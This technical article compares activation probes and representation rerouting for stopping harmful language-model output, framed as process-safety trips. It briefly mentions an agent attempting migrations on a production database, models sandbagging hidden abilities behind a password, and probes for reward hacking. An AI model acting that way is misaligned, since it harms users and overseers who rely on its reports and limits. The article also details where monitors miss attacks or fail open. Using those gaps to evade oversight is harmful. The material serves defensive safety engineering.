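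The second row of the table is the closest to Anthropic's base case, although that probe reads all layers and has a different loss. The probe in the second row has very low miss rates, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs and 75% of a set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. For each classifier with an adjustable threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Other weights would give other thresholds, so some of the differences between rows reflect the threshold rather than the probe.

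The selected probe still missed about one in four multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several messages. That was twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted to classify the text. Gemini also had a lower weighted error overall, at 2.0% against 2.6%, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Both companies combine the two kinds of classifier in a cascade, with the probe first.

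Two probes of the same design can also differ, because training starts from random numbers. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. Switching from the plain linear probe to the best design cut the error by 13 times as much as picking the best run typically did.

### The Iris probe and its running memory

The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam, the model of the company Reflection AI, is called the Iris Cyber Probe. It uses recurrence, which means that it carries a memory from one token to the next. The update resembles the moving average:

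new memory = g × new content + (1 − g) × old memory

Instead of using a fixed g, the probe calculates g from the current token, separately for each of the 128 numbers in its memory. When g is close to 0, the probe keeps most of the old value, so a suspicious request can in principle still affect the score thousands of tokens later. When g is close to 1, new content replaces the old value.

At each token, the probe reads the 5,120 activations that enter one layer of Beam, condenses them to 64 numbers, updates its memory and calculates a score with σ. The condensing step uses about 94% of the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters. The researchers left the logits unsmoothed because that worked better on validation data.

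Iris differs from the Gemini and Anthropic probes in its labels. A language model divides each training conversation into chunks, each consisting of one request, action or explanation. A judge, also a language model, then works through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk. If an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both branches, and it labels the chunk only if every remaining path leads to the same verdict. The training set has just over a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and the judge classified 22% of these chunks as harmful.

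Labelling each chunk of a conversation takes much more work than labelling the whole conversation, but it can help a probe locate harm. The researchers trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in whether they had one label per chunk or one per conversation, and repeated this at three learning rates. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless cases. At one learning rate, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, and the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641. But the conversation-trained probe was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. One label per conversation could therefore be enough for a trip that only suspends accounts overnight, but a trip that has to interrupt harmful answers and leave harmless ones alone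 must locate the harm within the conversation.

Memory helps similarly. A probe with no memory, trained on the same chunk labels, found 83.3% of harmful chunks, while Iris found 93.1%. On whole conversations, the gap shrank to 1.4 points. The two designs performed about equally with 10,000 training chunks. Iris did better only with more data, and was still improving at a million chunks. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of its training set, perhaps because a linear formula has less to learn.

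### What Iris misses

The test set contains 6,282 traces, 2,828 of which have at least one harmful chunk. A trace is the complete record of a conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool use. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5% or at most 1% of harmless traces in a separate validation set. They also tested three general-purpose language models as text classifiers on the same task, giving each a written policy and calling it once per chunk.

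| Monitor | Detected at the 5% setting | Missed | Detected at the 1% setting | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 94.1% | 5.9% | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Probe without memory | 92.7% | 7.3% | 75.7% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.6% | 7.4% | 64.9% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 90.7% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 14.2% | 40.1% | 59.9% |

The worked example's figure of 215 harmful answers a year is based on the 5.9% miss rate. The stricter 1% setting would raise it to about 723. In the test itself, that setting reduced flagged harmless traces from 188 to 34 but increased missed harmful traces from 168 to about 560.

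Neither setting would satisfy the specimen specification, which allows a miss rate of 0.059 only if false trips occur on at most one in 2,000 harmless conversations. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged about one in 18 harmless traces. Everyday traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than these difficult traces.

Iris leads Kimi K3 by 1.5 points at the 5% setting, a small margin given standard errors of 0.6 and 0.9 points. At the 1% setting it leads by 15 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, Iris had the advantage of training on a million decisions by the same judge whose labels define the right answers in the test, while the text classifiers had only the written policy. The text classifiers did better than Iris on short, isolated requests from a different source when the permitted false alarm rate was low.

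Trace detection is also a lenient measure, because a flag anywhere in a harmful trace counts, even if it comes too late. At the 1% setting, Iris detected 65.0% of individual harmful chunks. A designer who wants few false trips from this probe would have to accept missing about a third of the harmful chunks.

### Other recent designs

Several companies are building this kind of sensor, and their designs differ. Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* in November 2026. According to Alfano and colleagues, its classifier combines a small neural network with attention and a decay, which presumably makes older tokens count for less and should limit dilution in long conversations. Its labels apply to whole turns, so they are coarser than those for Iris. *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*, an October 2026 report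 by Lubana and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes built into the software that serves the model, but Goodfire has not released that integration openly.

OpenAI also uses probes on its own staff's traffic. They are "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model and an investigative agent (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

A probe can also take its input from a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on these features outperformed probes on raw activations. When there is computing power to spare, it instead recommends prompted probing, which combines a written monitoring question with a probe, needs fewer training examples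 and generalises well. A trip that uses prompted probing needs extra computation, because the guarded model's ordinary run does not include the question.

### Why a probe is not a pressure gauge

In a typical pressure transmitter, the fluid bends a thin diaphragm, and the electronics convert the bending into a signal. The relation between pressure and signal follows from physics, and engineers can check it by applying a known pressure. The pressure being measured is also what bursts the tank.

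A probe measures a pattern in the activations that accompanied harmful examples in training, and this pattern may also depend on circumstances unrelated to harm. A pressure transmitter still works when connected to a longer pipe, but Gemini's attention probe went from missing one attack in ten to nearly nine in ten when the text around the request got longer. The researchers found this by testing the probe and could not have found it by inspecting its weights.

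The flexibility also has advantages, because new labels turn the same kind of probe into a detector for a different hazard. A plant that wanted to measure temperature instead of pressure would have to buy a different instrument. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score on a task instead of doing it properly. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour.

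An engineer calibrates a pressure transmitter against a more accurate instrument, but the reference for a probe is usually another language model. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a classifier they built from Claude Sonnet 4, and found that labels from their system for generating training data worked about as well. Iris also learned from its judge. The Gemini study is a partial exception because cybersecurity experts wrote or selected its short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them.

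The judge for Iris makes mistakes. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 21% of the supposedly harmless chunks in harmful traces, but under 1% of chunks in entirely harmless traces. When the researchers read some of the 21%, many appeared to be harmful after all. A probe can be more accurate than the judge it learns from if the judge's errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out over a million examples. But the probe learns any consistent errors. Suppose the judge always overlooks one kind of attack that makes up 5% of the total, and Iris overlooks it too. If Iris misses 5.9% of the rest, its real miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.059, or 10.6%, while the measured rate is still 5.9%. The test also leaves out chunks the judge could not reach a verdict on, which are probably the hardest.

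People can't easily check activation readings for themselves, whereas an operator who sees 80 bar on a gauge knows what it means. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. These descriptions could help an engineer investigate an odd alarm, though the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions.

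Another approach is to use parts of the guarded model that people can already interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and how they affect the output. Without labelled examples, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A designer who insists on a sensor that people can understand must therefore expect, at present, to miss more harmful text.

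The meaning of a probe's score also depends on the guarded model's weights, whereas a pressure transmitter keeps its calibration when the plant replaces the tank. In the toy example, the activations 4, −1 and 0.5 produced a logit of 3.1 and a score of 0.96. A second model could work identically except that the first and third activations have swapped places. It would write exactly the same text, but the probe would receive 0.5, −1 and 4, giving a logit of −3.2 and a score of 0.04. The trip would no longer act, even though every part of it was working. Ordinary retraining changes activations in a less orderly way and often by much less, so the old probe may still work reasonably well. Its old test results cannot establish that, because they came from a different model.

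## Interruption trained into the model's own weights

Unlike a probe, representation rerouting changes the guarded model itself. Its mechanism has little in common with the trips in a plant, although Zou and colleagues called the result a "circuit breaker".

### How rerouting works

Training needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that does not refuse. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and some harmless questions that sound harmful.

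Because Llama 3, one of the two language models in the main experiment, already refused most harmful requests, the researchers deleted the requests from its circuit breaker set and kept only the answers. They wanted to change what happens inside the model after a refusal has failed. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

During training, the original model and the new one process the same text, and the researchers compare their activations at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, the penalty is

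rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original, new))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For text in the retain set, the penalty is the distance between the two lists:

retain loss = ‖new − original‖

Suppose harmful text produces (3, 4) in a toy model with two activations. If the new model produces (4, 3), the cosine between the two is 0.96 and the penalty is high. If it produces (4, −3), the cosine and the penalty are both 0. At (−3, −4) the cosine is −1 but the penalty is still 0, so the penalty does not push the activations beyond a right angle. For harmless text, a change from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) adds a penalty of 0.5.

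The total loss at step t of T is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama 3, α is 10, so the weight on disrupting harmful text falls from 10 to 5 during training while the weight on preserving the rest rises from 0 to 5. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one chip. It produces an adapter, a small set of extra model weights that developers can merge into the model afterwards. Other researchers may need longer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 steps because preliminary runs on its models showed that 150 were too few.

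Rerouting garbles the answer because the later layers receive activations unlike any they learned to handle. The user often sees the start of a harmful answer and then meaningless text. Sometimes the activations change while the model is still processing its input, before it has written anything. In either case, the user gets no explanation.

### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, without any attack and with nine different attacks. The attacks included hand-written prompts, automated searches for effective wording, translation and direct interference with the model's internals. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer and two capability scores. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10, and Open LLM averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

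| Model | No attack | Average of ten conditions | Worst condition | MT-Bench | Open LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 57.8% | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against one attack | 16.5% | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B, rerouted | 4.9% | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 12.4% | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, rerouted | 1.2% | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

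The rerouted model was never trained on these attacks. Rerouting targets the harmful answer, which can be much the same whatever prompt produced it. The protection still depends on the training examples, and it was weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the circuit breaker set.

The method also worked against images altered to provoke harmful answers, cutting their success rate from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the researchers forced a model that uses tools to begin its reply with a harmful tool call, it complied in 14% of cases, compared with 82% without the method.

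The same paper compared rerouting with probes trained on the same examples. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that the two methods refused about equally often on everyday conversations. Across five conditions, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 9.0% of requests with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the true gap may be wider. However, these probes lacked the smoothing and memory of later designs.

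### Later tests of the protection

The 2024 paper concentrated on single exchanges, and later tests found more failures in longer conversations. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B. Rerouting reduced the attacks' average success rate from 45.6% to 17.0%. Adding a separate program that rewords the model's answers reduced it to 3.0%. The rewording misleads the software that automated attackers use to measure their progress.

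Results also vary between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack quite different from those that defences usually train on. Rerouting cut the attack's success rate from 89.6% to 9.8% on Google's Gemma 7B, but only from 87.1% to 45.7% on Llama 3 8B, which an engineer could not have predicted from the Gemma result.

Xie and colleagues also reported that Llama 3's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 42.8 after rerouting, and suggested that garbled output was the cause. The 42.8 is probably an error, because their table lists identical scores for the rerouted Llama 3 and Mistral models on both this test and a general knowledge test. Zou and colleagues measured a drop from 78.6 to 78.5 on the same mathematics problems.

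### Harmless prompts that it refuses or garbles

Zou and colleagues checked for false trips with 500 harmless requests from WildChat. Llama 3 refused 2.2% of them before rerouting and 6.2% afterwards, and Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. These figures include garbled replies, which the researchers detected by how improbable the text was. The increase for Llama 3 is one request in 25, whereas the specimen specification allows one false trip in 2,000 harmless conversations.

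The increase in refusals is larger for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about what a drug does to the body. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrained Llama 3 with rerouting, adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data, and then measured refusals on four collections of harmless prompts. The last column shows the paper's own version of the method.

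| Collection | Original | Rerouted | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| OKTest | 9.0% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |

X-Boundary adds borderline harmless examples to the retain set, and a third loss that separates their representations from those of refusals. It stopped multi-turn attacks about as well as ordinary rerouting did, so most of the extra refusals were not needed for the protection. Refusal training can also cause extra refusals. Llama 3 refused 57.3% of the prompts in PHTest after Lu and colleagues used refusal training alone. In a smaller test by Xie and colleagues, a model trained with rerouting refused 16.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 39.5% after refusal training.

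Counting refusals can miss the worst failures. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3 using the official rerouting recipe. The retrained model garbled 77.1% of its replies to a hard set of harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 22.1% for Mistral. Llama 3's refusal rate on the same prompts fell by 48.6 percentage points, because a garbled reply does not count as a refusal. An engineer who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the model had become more helpful. The capability scores also showed little sign of the problem, with MT-Bench down by just 0.18.

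These figures come from a retrained model and difficult prompts, so they do not contradict the 6.2% on everyday requests. The original released checkpoint also behaves differently on MT-Bench. But the figures show that a developer who follows the recipe cannot rely on published scores and has to read the resulting model's answers to harmless prompts.

AnchorRep, a related method, pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a different model and uses four further losses to preserve normal behaviour. Models trained with it gave no garbled replies in the main tests. They sometimes respond to harmful requests with fluent answers that contain nothing usable, such as descriptions of invented devices. This is less disruptive than gibberish, but it makes it harder for a reviewer to tell whether the safeguard worked.

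### Is it a circuit breaker?

Rerouting lacks four features of an electrical circuit breaker. The breaker is separate from the appliance, it disconnects the supply when the current is too high, its switch shows that it has tripped, and an electrician can test or replace it without touching the appliance.

| What an engineer needs | Trip with a separate probe | Rerouted model |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | Probe and threshold | None; the response is part of the model's weights |
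| Trip point | A threshold that staff can change | None; changing the response means retraining |
| Record of each trip | Score and stop command | None, unless someone adds a detector |
| Proof test | Check that a harmful prompt produces a stop command | Judge the whole model's answer |
| Bypass | Switch off the stop command | Run the model without its adapter, if it is still separate |

Proof testing is especially hard because the model has also learned to refuse. If it refuses a harmful test prompt, the tester learns nothing about what rerouting would have done had the refusal failed. Even without rerouting, the original Llama 3 refused or otherwise failed to comply with nearly nine in ten HarmBench requests. A useful test therefore has to get past the refusals first, and even then the tester has only the answer to judge.

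A probe could partly restore the missing record. Zou and colleagues noticed that the activations often become much larger when rerouting acts, and suggested that a probe could detect this, stop the output and explain to the user why. Rerouting and the probe together would provide a signal to log and a stop command to test, but the combination would be a trip only because of the probe. The probe would also give no signal when rerouting failed to act.

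### What it has in its favour

Rerouting adds no computation once developers have merged the adapter into the model, although this saves little compared with a linear probe.

Rerouting trained into the weights also has no external service that can crash or time out. It is present whenever the model is running, so its unavailability is practically zero. But outages account for only about four of the 219 harmful answers a year in the worked example, so the miss rate matters far more.

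The most distinctive advantage of rerouting is that the protection is in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. A company that publishes a model cannot make users install a probe. Rerouting helps when people run the model unchanged, but much less when they train it further, even if they mean no harm.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that the suppression "rapidly becomes ineffective". A user who adapted such a model to a harmless task could remove the safeguard without noticing.

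Refusal training has a similar weakness, although researchers disagree about the cause. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that further training shifts and distorts the representations associated with refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that much of the internal representation survives harmless training, but its connection to refusing breaks down. Either way, test results from before the further training no longer describe the model.

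### A safer design, with the hazard still inside

Rerouting is best classed as a change to the design of the guarded model, even though it reacts to what is happening inside the model, as a trip does. A thick-walled tank doesn't react in this way, but some other plant designs do. In many nuclear reactors, the fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which slows the reaction. This response is a property of the fuel, and no one can switch it off separately. Engineers treat it as part of the reactor's inherent safety and install trips as well.

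Zou and colleagues' description of the model as "intrinsically safer" is therefore reasonable as a comparison with the original, but it does not mean the hazard has gone. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied rerouting to models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, the rerouted models performed almost as well as before, and removing the adapter returned them to their earlier state, so rerouting had blocked access to the ability without erasing it.

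Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to removing the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the Wikipedia training, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. These models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking made that harder, so the two methods complement each other, though neither withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

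In a layer of protection analysis, a safer design reduces the number of demands on the trip. The worked example has 3,650 demands a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.06 and a target of at most 36.5 harmful answers a year. If rerouting removed 90% of the demands, in line with the 2024 average for Llama 3, 365 would remain and the trip would miss about 22. If rerouting removed only 63%, as in the multi-turn tests by Gong and colleagues, the trip would miss about 82, more than twice the target.

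Both results assume that the probe misses the same share of the remaining demands, but those may be harder to recognise. Rerouting also changes the activations that the probe reads. Developers who want both rerouting and a probe should reroute the model first, then train the probe on the new activations and measure the demand rate and miss rate again.

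## Stopping the model in time and in the right way

The designers of a separate trip have to choose when and how to stop the model. A correct alarm is useless if the final element acts after the harm, and an abrupt stop sometimes causes harm of its own. Rerouting avoids both choices because it garbles a harmful answer from inside the model.

### How much time a trip has

Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, assuming the trip does not act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from IEC 61508. The trip cannot use the whole period, because a measurement such as pressure must first reach the trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining magazine issue, therefore counts the time available to the trip from that moment.

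Suppose the pressure in the tank takes 60 seconds to reach the high-high trip point after the controller fails, and another 40 to burst the tank. The process safety time is 100 seconds, but the trip has only the last 40 to act. If the transmitter takes 1 second, the logic solver 0.5 and the valve 12, the trip responds in 13.5 seconds.

A common rule of thumb gives the trip at most half the available time, here 20 seconds. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, says the margin allows for ageing, because valves start to stick and dirt slows sensors. A trip that uses exactly half its time when new can slow by 7% a year for ten years before it is too late. Dearden thinks 7% is alarmingly high and suggests assuming 2% for valves in clean service and 0.5% for logic solvers.

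Siemens' *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for plant safety controllers, tells designers always to assume the maximum response time. Software slows down when many people use it at once, so for a language model the maximum is the slowest response at the busiest hour.

### The deadline for text and for tool calls

Streamed text becomes harmful once the user has received enough of it to use. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, a set of instructions becomes usable after 300 tokens, and the probe's score crosses the threshold at token 100. The trip then has four seconds to stop the output. If scoring and stopping take 0.2 seconds, the user receives ten more tokens, which probably don't matter. But if the dangerous part is a single line, those ten tokens could contain all of it.

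A tool call sets a stricter deadline for the trip, which has to act after the model finishes writing the call and before the software runs it. The call has no effect while the model is writing it, but the damage may be complete a moment after it runs. If a one-line command deletes a database table, stopping the model afterwards does not bring the table back.

Software can hold a finished tool call or unsent tokens for as long as necessary, which is not possible with a rising pressure in a process plant. If the software releases nothing without permission, a slow trip causes a delay rather than an accident.

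### When the Iris probe raises its first alert

Detection rates can hide late alerts. Alfano and colleagues also recorded when Iris first flagged each of the 2,828 harmful test traces. These are the results at the 5% setting:

| First alert | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 9.9% |
| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56.1% |
| Later | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

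Iris detected 94.1% of the traces, but only 65.9% by the end of the first harmful chunk. If every later alert came too late, the miss rate for a trip would be 34.1% instead of 5.9%, and the worked example would have about 1,243 harmful answers a year instead of 215.

The true figure is probably lower, because the first harmful chunk may be the user's request, and an alert during the model's reply can then still cut the reply short. There are also errors in the other direction, because one chunk can contain both the model's reasoning and the tool call that follows from it. An alert "within" that chunk may come after the call is complete.

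Another test checked whether the alerts came before the answer began. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attacks on Beam. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, Iris flagged 1,171 of them (91%) before the answer began, so a trip could have acted before the user saw a word. Iris flagged another 24 during the answer. However, Shade received no feedback from Iris, and an attacker who encountered the trip in service could adapt to it.

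### What it costs to hold back tokens

To use early alerts, the service has to hold each token until its score arrives. The researchers measured how much this score-gated delivery slowed Beam running on four GPUs. With 64 people using the model at once and the probe sharing one of the GPUs, the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time for a whole response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds. The system also produced 4.8% fewer tokens.

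Giving the probe a fifth GPU of its own cut the loss of output to 0.6%, and the median response took 3.50 seconds. But output per GPU was about 20% lower, because the extra GPU produced no text.

Adding a tenth of a second before the first token is a minor drawback for a chatbot. The medians are less useful to a safety engineer because they don't show how slow the slowest half of the responses were. Gating makes this less serious, since a slow score only keeps the user waiting. In the benchmark, the users' software held back the tokens. A real trip would have to hold them on the operator's side, because a malicious user could change their own software so that it doesn't wait.

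### Choosing the final element

Holding tokens is one of several ways to stop a model, and companies documented uses of all of them in 2026. Most of these systems use text classifiers rather than probes, but the final element works the same way with either.

| Final element | Documented use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End generation | Claude API, for streamed answers | The user keeps what has already arrived |
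| Refuse before any output | Claude API | The danger must already show in the request |
| Withhold tokens | Claude API, for answers sent whole; Beam in a benchmark | Delay |
| Block a tool call | Claude Code and Codex | Earlier calls have already taken effect |
| Switch to a weaker model | Claude Fable models | The weaker model may still be able to help |
| Refer to a person | Claude Code and Codex | The person may be away, or may approve out of habit |

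Other companies' software uses Claude through the Claude API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a classifier can decline a request to this API before Claude produces any output or partway through its answer. When the classifier stops an answer partway, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a malicious user who has already read it has no reason to do the same.

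Developers can also have another model answer the declined request. If the answer was streaming, the replacement model continues from the partial text. If the service was going to send the answer whole, it discards the partial text and the replacement starts over. Starting over is the better safe state because the replacement does not build on text that the classifier stopped.

Switching to a weaker model resembles running the Claus reactor on air, because the service continues with less capability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology and so gives less help to someone with bad intentions. Requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The switch is safe only if the weaker model can't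 provide the dangerous help, so developers have to test that model too. If the weaker model is overloaded, the original refusal stands.

Users should also be able to see when a trip has acted. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable less effective on some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the company apologised after an outcry and made the change of model visible. If a trip is hidden, users can't report mistakes and may rely on deliberately degraded work.

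For tool calls, the final element usually blocks the call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this reviewer let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for its agent Codex, which checks actions that would reach outside the agent's restricted environment. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 went to review and seven were denied. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

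A person who is asked for permission may not stop the model when they should. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic says that people stop paying attention after enough of them. The person may also be away. According to nocode.tech, which cites an analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, one version of Claude Code waited 60 seconds for an answer to a question and then told the model to proceed. When a system asks a person for a safety decision, it has to treat no answer as a refusal.

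### When the probe crashes, lags or reads nonsense

A de-energise-to-trip valve closes whenever its signal disappears. For a probe, the equivalent is a permit, where the server releases a token or runs a tool call only after it receives a valid score below the threshold. If the server instead carries on until it receives a stop command, it can't distinguish a crashed probe from a harmless conversation, because neither produces a command.

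If the probe crashes under a permit system, the scores stop and so does the output. Restarting the probe mid-conversation is harder if it has a memory, as Iris does, because the memory goes back to zero. The restarted probe has no record of a suspicious request made 2,000 tokens earlier, so its scores look normal. The service should either end the conversation or rerun the probe over all of it.

**Lag.** Alfano and colleagues set a limit of 30 seconds on waiting for the probe. If the system needs a permit to deliver tokens, a stalled probe leaves the user waiting for half a minute. If tokens flow until a stop command arrives, the same stall could let out 1,500 tokens at 50 a second. The OPC Foundation's industrial communications standard covers this case by defining *safety function response time* as the worst-case time to reach the safe state, even when parts of the trip are faulty.

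A late permit can also be applied to the wrong item. Each permit should name the token or tool call it covers, so that a score for token 40 cannot release token 60. Similarly, Claude Code can deny an action if other software changes it after the review, because nobody has reviewed the new version.

If a fault produces activations that are not valid numbers, the score becomes NaN ("not a number"), and a computer treats any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false. The rules "stop if the score is above 0.8" and "release only if the score is 0.8 or less" are identical for ordinary scores, but when the score is NaN, the first lets the token through and the second blocks it.

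Activations can also be wrong but plausible, for example if they come from the wrong layer or from a new version of the model. The probe then returns an ordinary low score, like a transmitter stuck at a normal reading, and failing closed doesn't help. The server can label the activations with their model version, layer and token position, and withhold the permit if a label doesn't match. Some of the remaining faults will show up only in a test with a known harmful prompt.

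Claude Code largely fails closed. Anthropic's documentation says it denies an action if the reviewing server's verdict is missing or unreadable, or if the check times out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's turn. If the server doesn't offer reviews for the session at all, Claude Code sends the actions to a classifier itself. Subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, are an exception. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review of a subagent's work, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to check it. This is more defensible than letting an unreviewed action run, because Claude Code has already applied its usual checks to each of the subagent's actions.

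The worked example assumed that every demand gets through during an outage. If the service instead fails closed, stopping whenever it detects a fault, the nine hours of outages no longer let through four harmful answers a year, but users lose nine hours of service. Only undetected faults and bypasses then count towards U. The specimen specification limits the lost service by switching to a restricted mode after one minute.

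### Latching, reset and bypass

Plant trips usually latch, meaning they stay tripped after the measurement returns to normal. Without a latch, closing the valve would lower the pressure, the lower pressure would reopen the valve, and the cycle would repeat with the original fault still present. Someone has to find out why the trip acted and then reset it by hand.

Iris is meant to stop flagging once the model refuses, so that the refusal can reach the user. Without a latch, the user can immediately try again. The latches that Anthropic documents are partial. After a switch to a weaker model, the Claude API sends later requests in that conversation to the weaker model for about an hour, but Anthropic warns developers that the original model may be tried again at any time. In the Claude apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Elsewhere,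 Anthropic advises developers to reset the conversation's context automatically after a refusal.

These choices suit a service in which many blocked requests are harmless, but not the specimen trip, because they leave the reset either to the person whose request triggered the trip or to no one.

Coding agents latch after repeated blocks. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Codex ends the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. When Claude Code runs unattended, there is nobody to ask, so Anthropic originally ended such runs at the limit. In the current version, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action, which is convenient but removes the latch.

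A bypass prevents all or part of a trip from working, usually for maintenance. In a plant, one danger is that a bypass meant to last an hour stays in place for months. Codex has a very narrow bypass that lets the user approve one retry of one denied action, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again. Claude Code similarly requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a project's history, because it doesn't name the branch. At the other extreme, Claude Code has a mode that switches off nearly all its checks for a whole session.

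The agent should not be able to authorise a bypass. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models as operators of a simulated chemical plant, where they could change settings and start pumps but could not bypass any of the 11 trips. Permission to bypass a trip should also be set by a stored rule. Claude Code follows restrictions that the user types into the conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

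### An agent halted halfway through a migration

So far, stopping has meant that nothing more happens, which is safe for text. But an agent that changes things in the world can be in the middle of a job when the trip acts. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent attempted migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a database that a live service depends on. Claude Code now blocks such production migrations by default.

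Suppose a user has authorised one anyway. An agent is moving a million customer records to a new table. It backs up the data, locks the old table so that nobody can change a record during the copying, copies the records, switches the website to the new table, and finally deletes the old one. The right response depends on when the trip acts:

| Agent halted | Condition of the service | Safe response |
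|---|---|---|
| After the backup | Nothing has changed | Stop |
| During the copying | Customers can't save anything | Unlock the old table and discard the copy |
| After the switch | The website works, and new orders are in the new table | Stop, and keep both tables |
| After the deletion | The website works, but there is no quick way back | Stop, and keep the backup |

If the trip ends generation during the copying, the table stays locked and the website is partly out of service until someone notices. The copying may also continue, since the database can keep running a command after the agent that sent it has stopped. Referring the decision to a person has the same effect on the website until they decide. Always undoing the work is no better, because going back to the old table after the switch would lose the new orders.

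*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a similar problem at the Large Hadron Collider, where safety constrains both the machine's states and the transitions between them. The collider's superconducting magnets store so much energy that the protection system has to extract it in a controlled way when something goes wrong.

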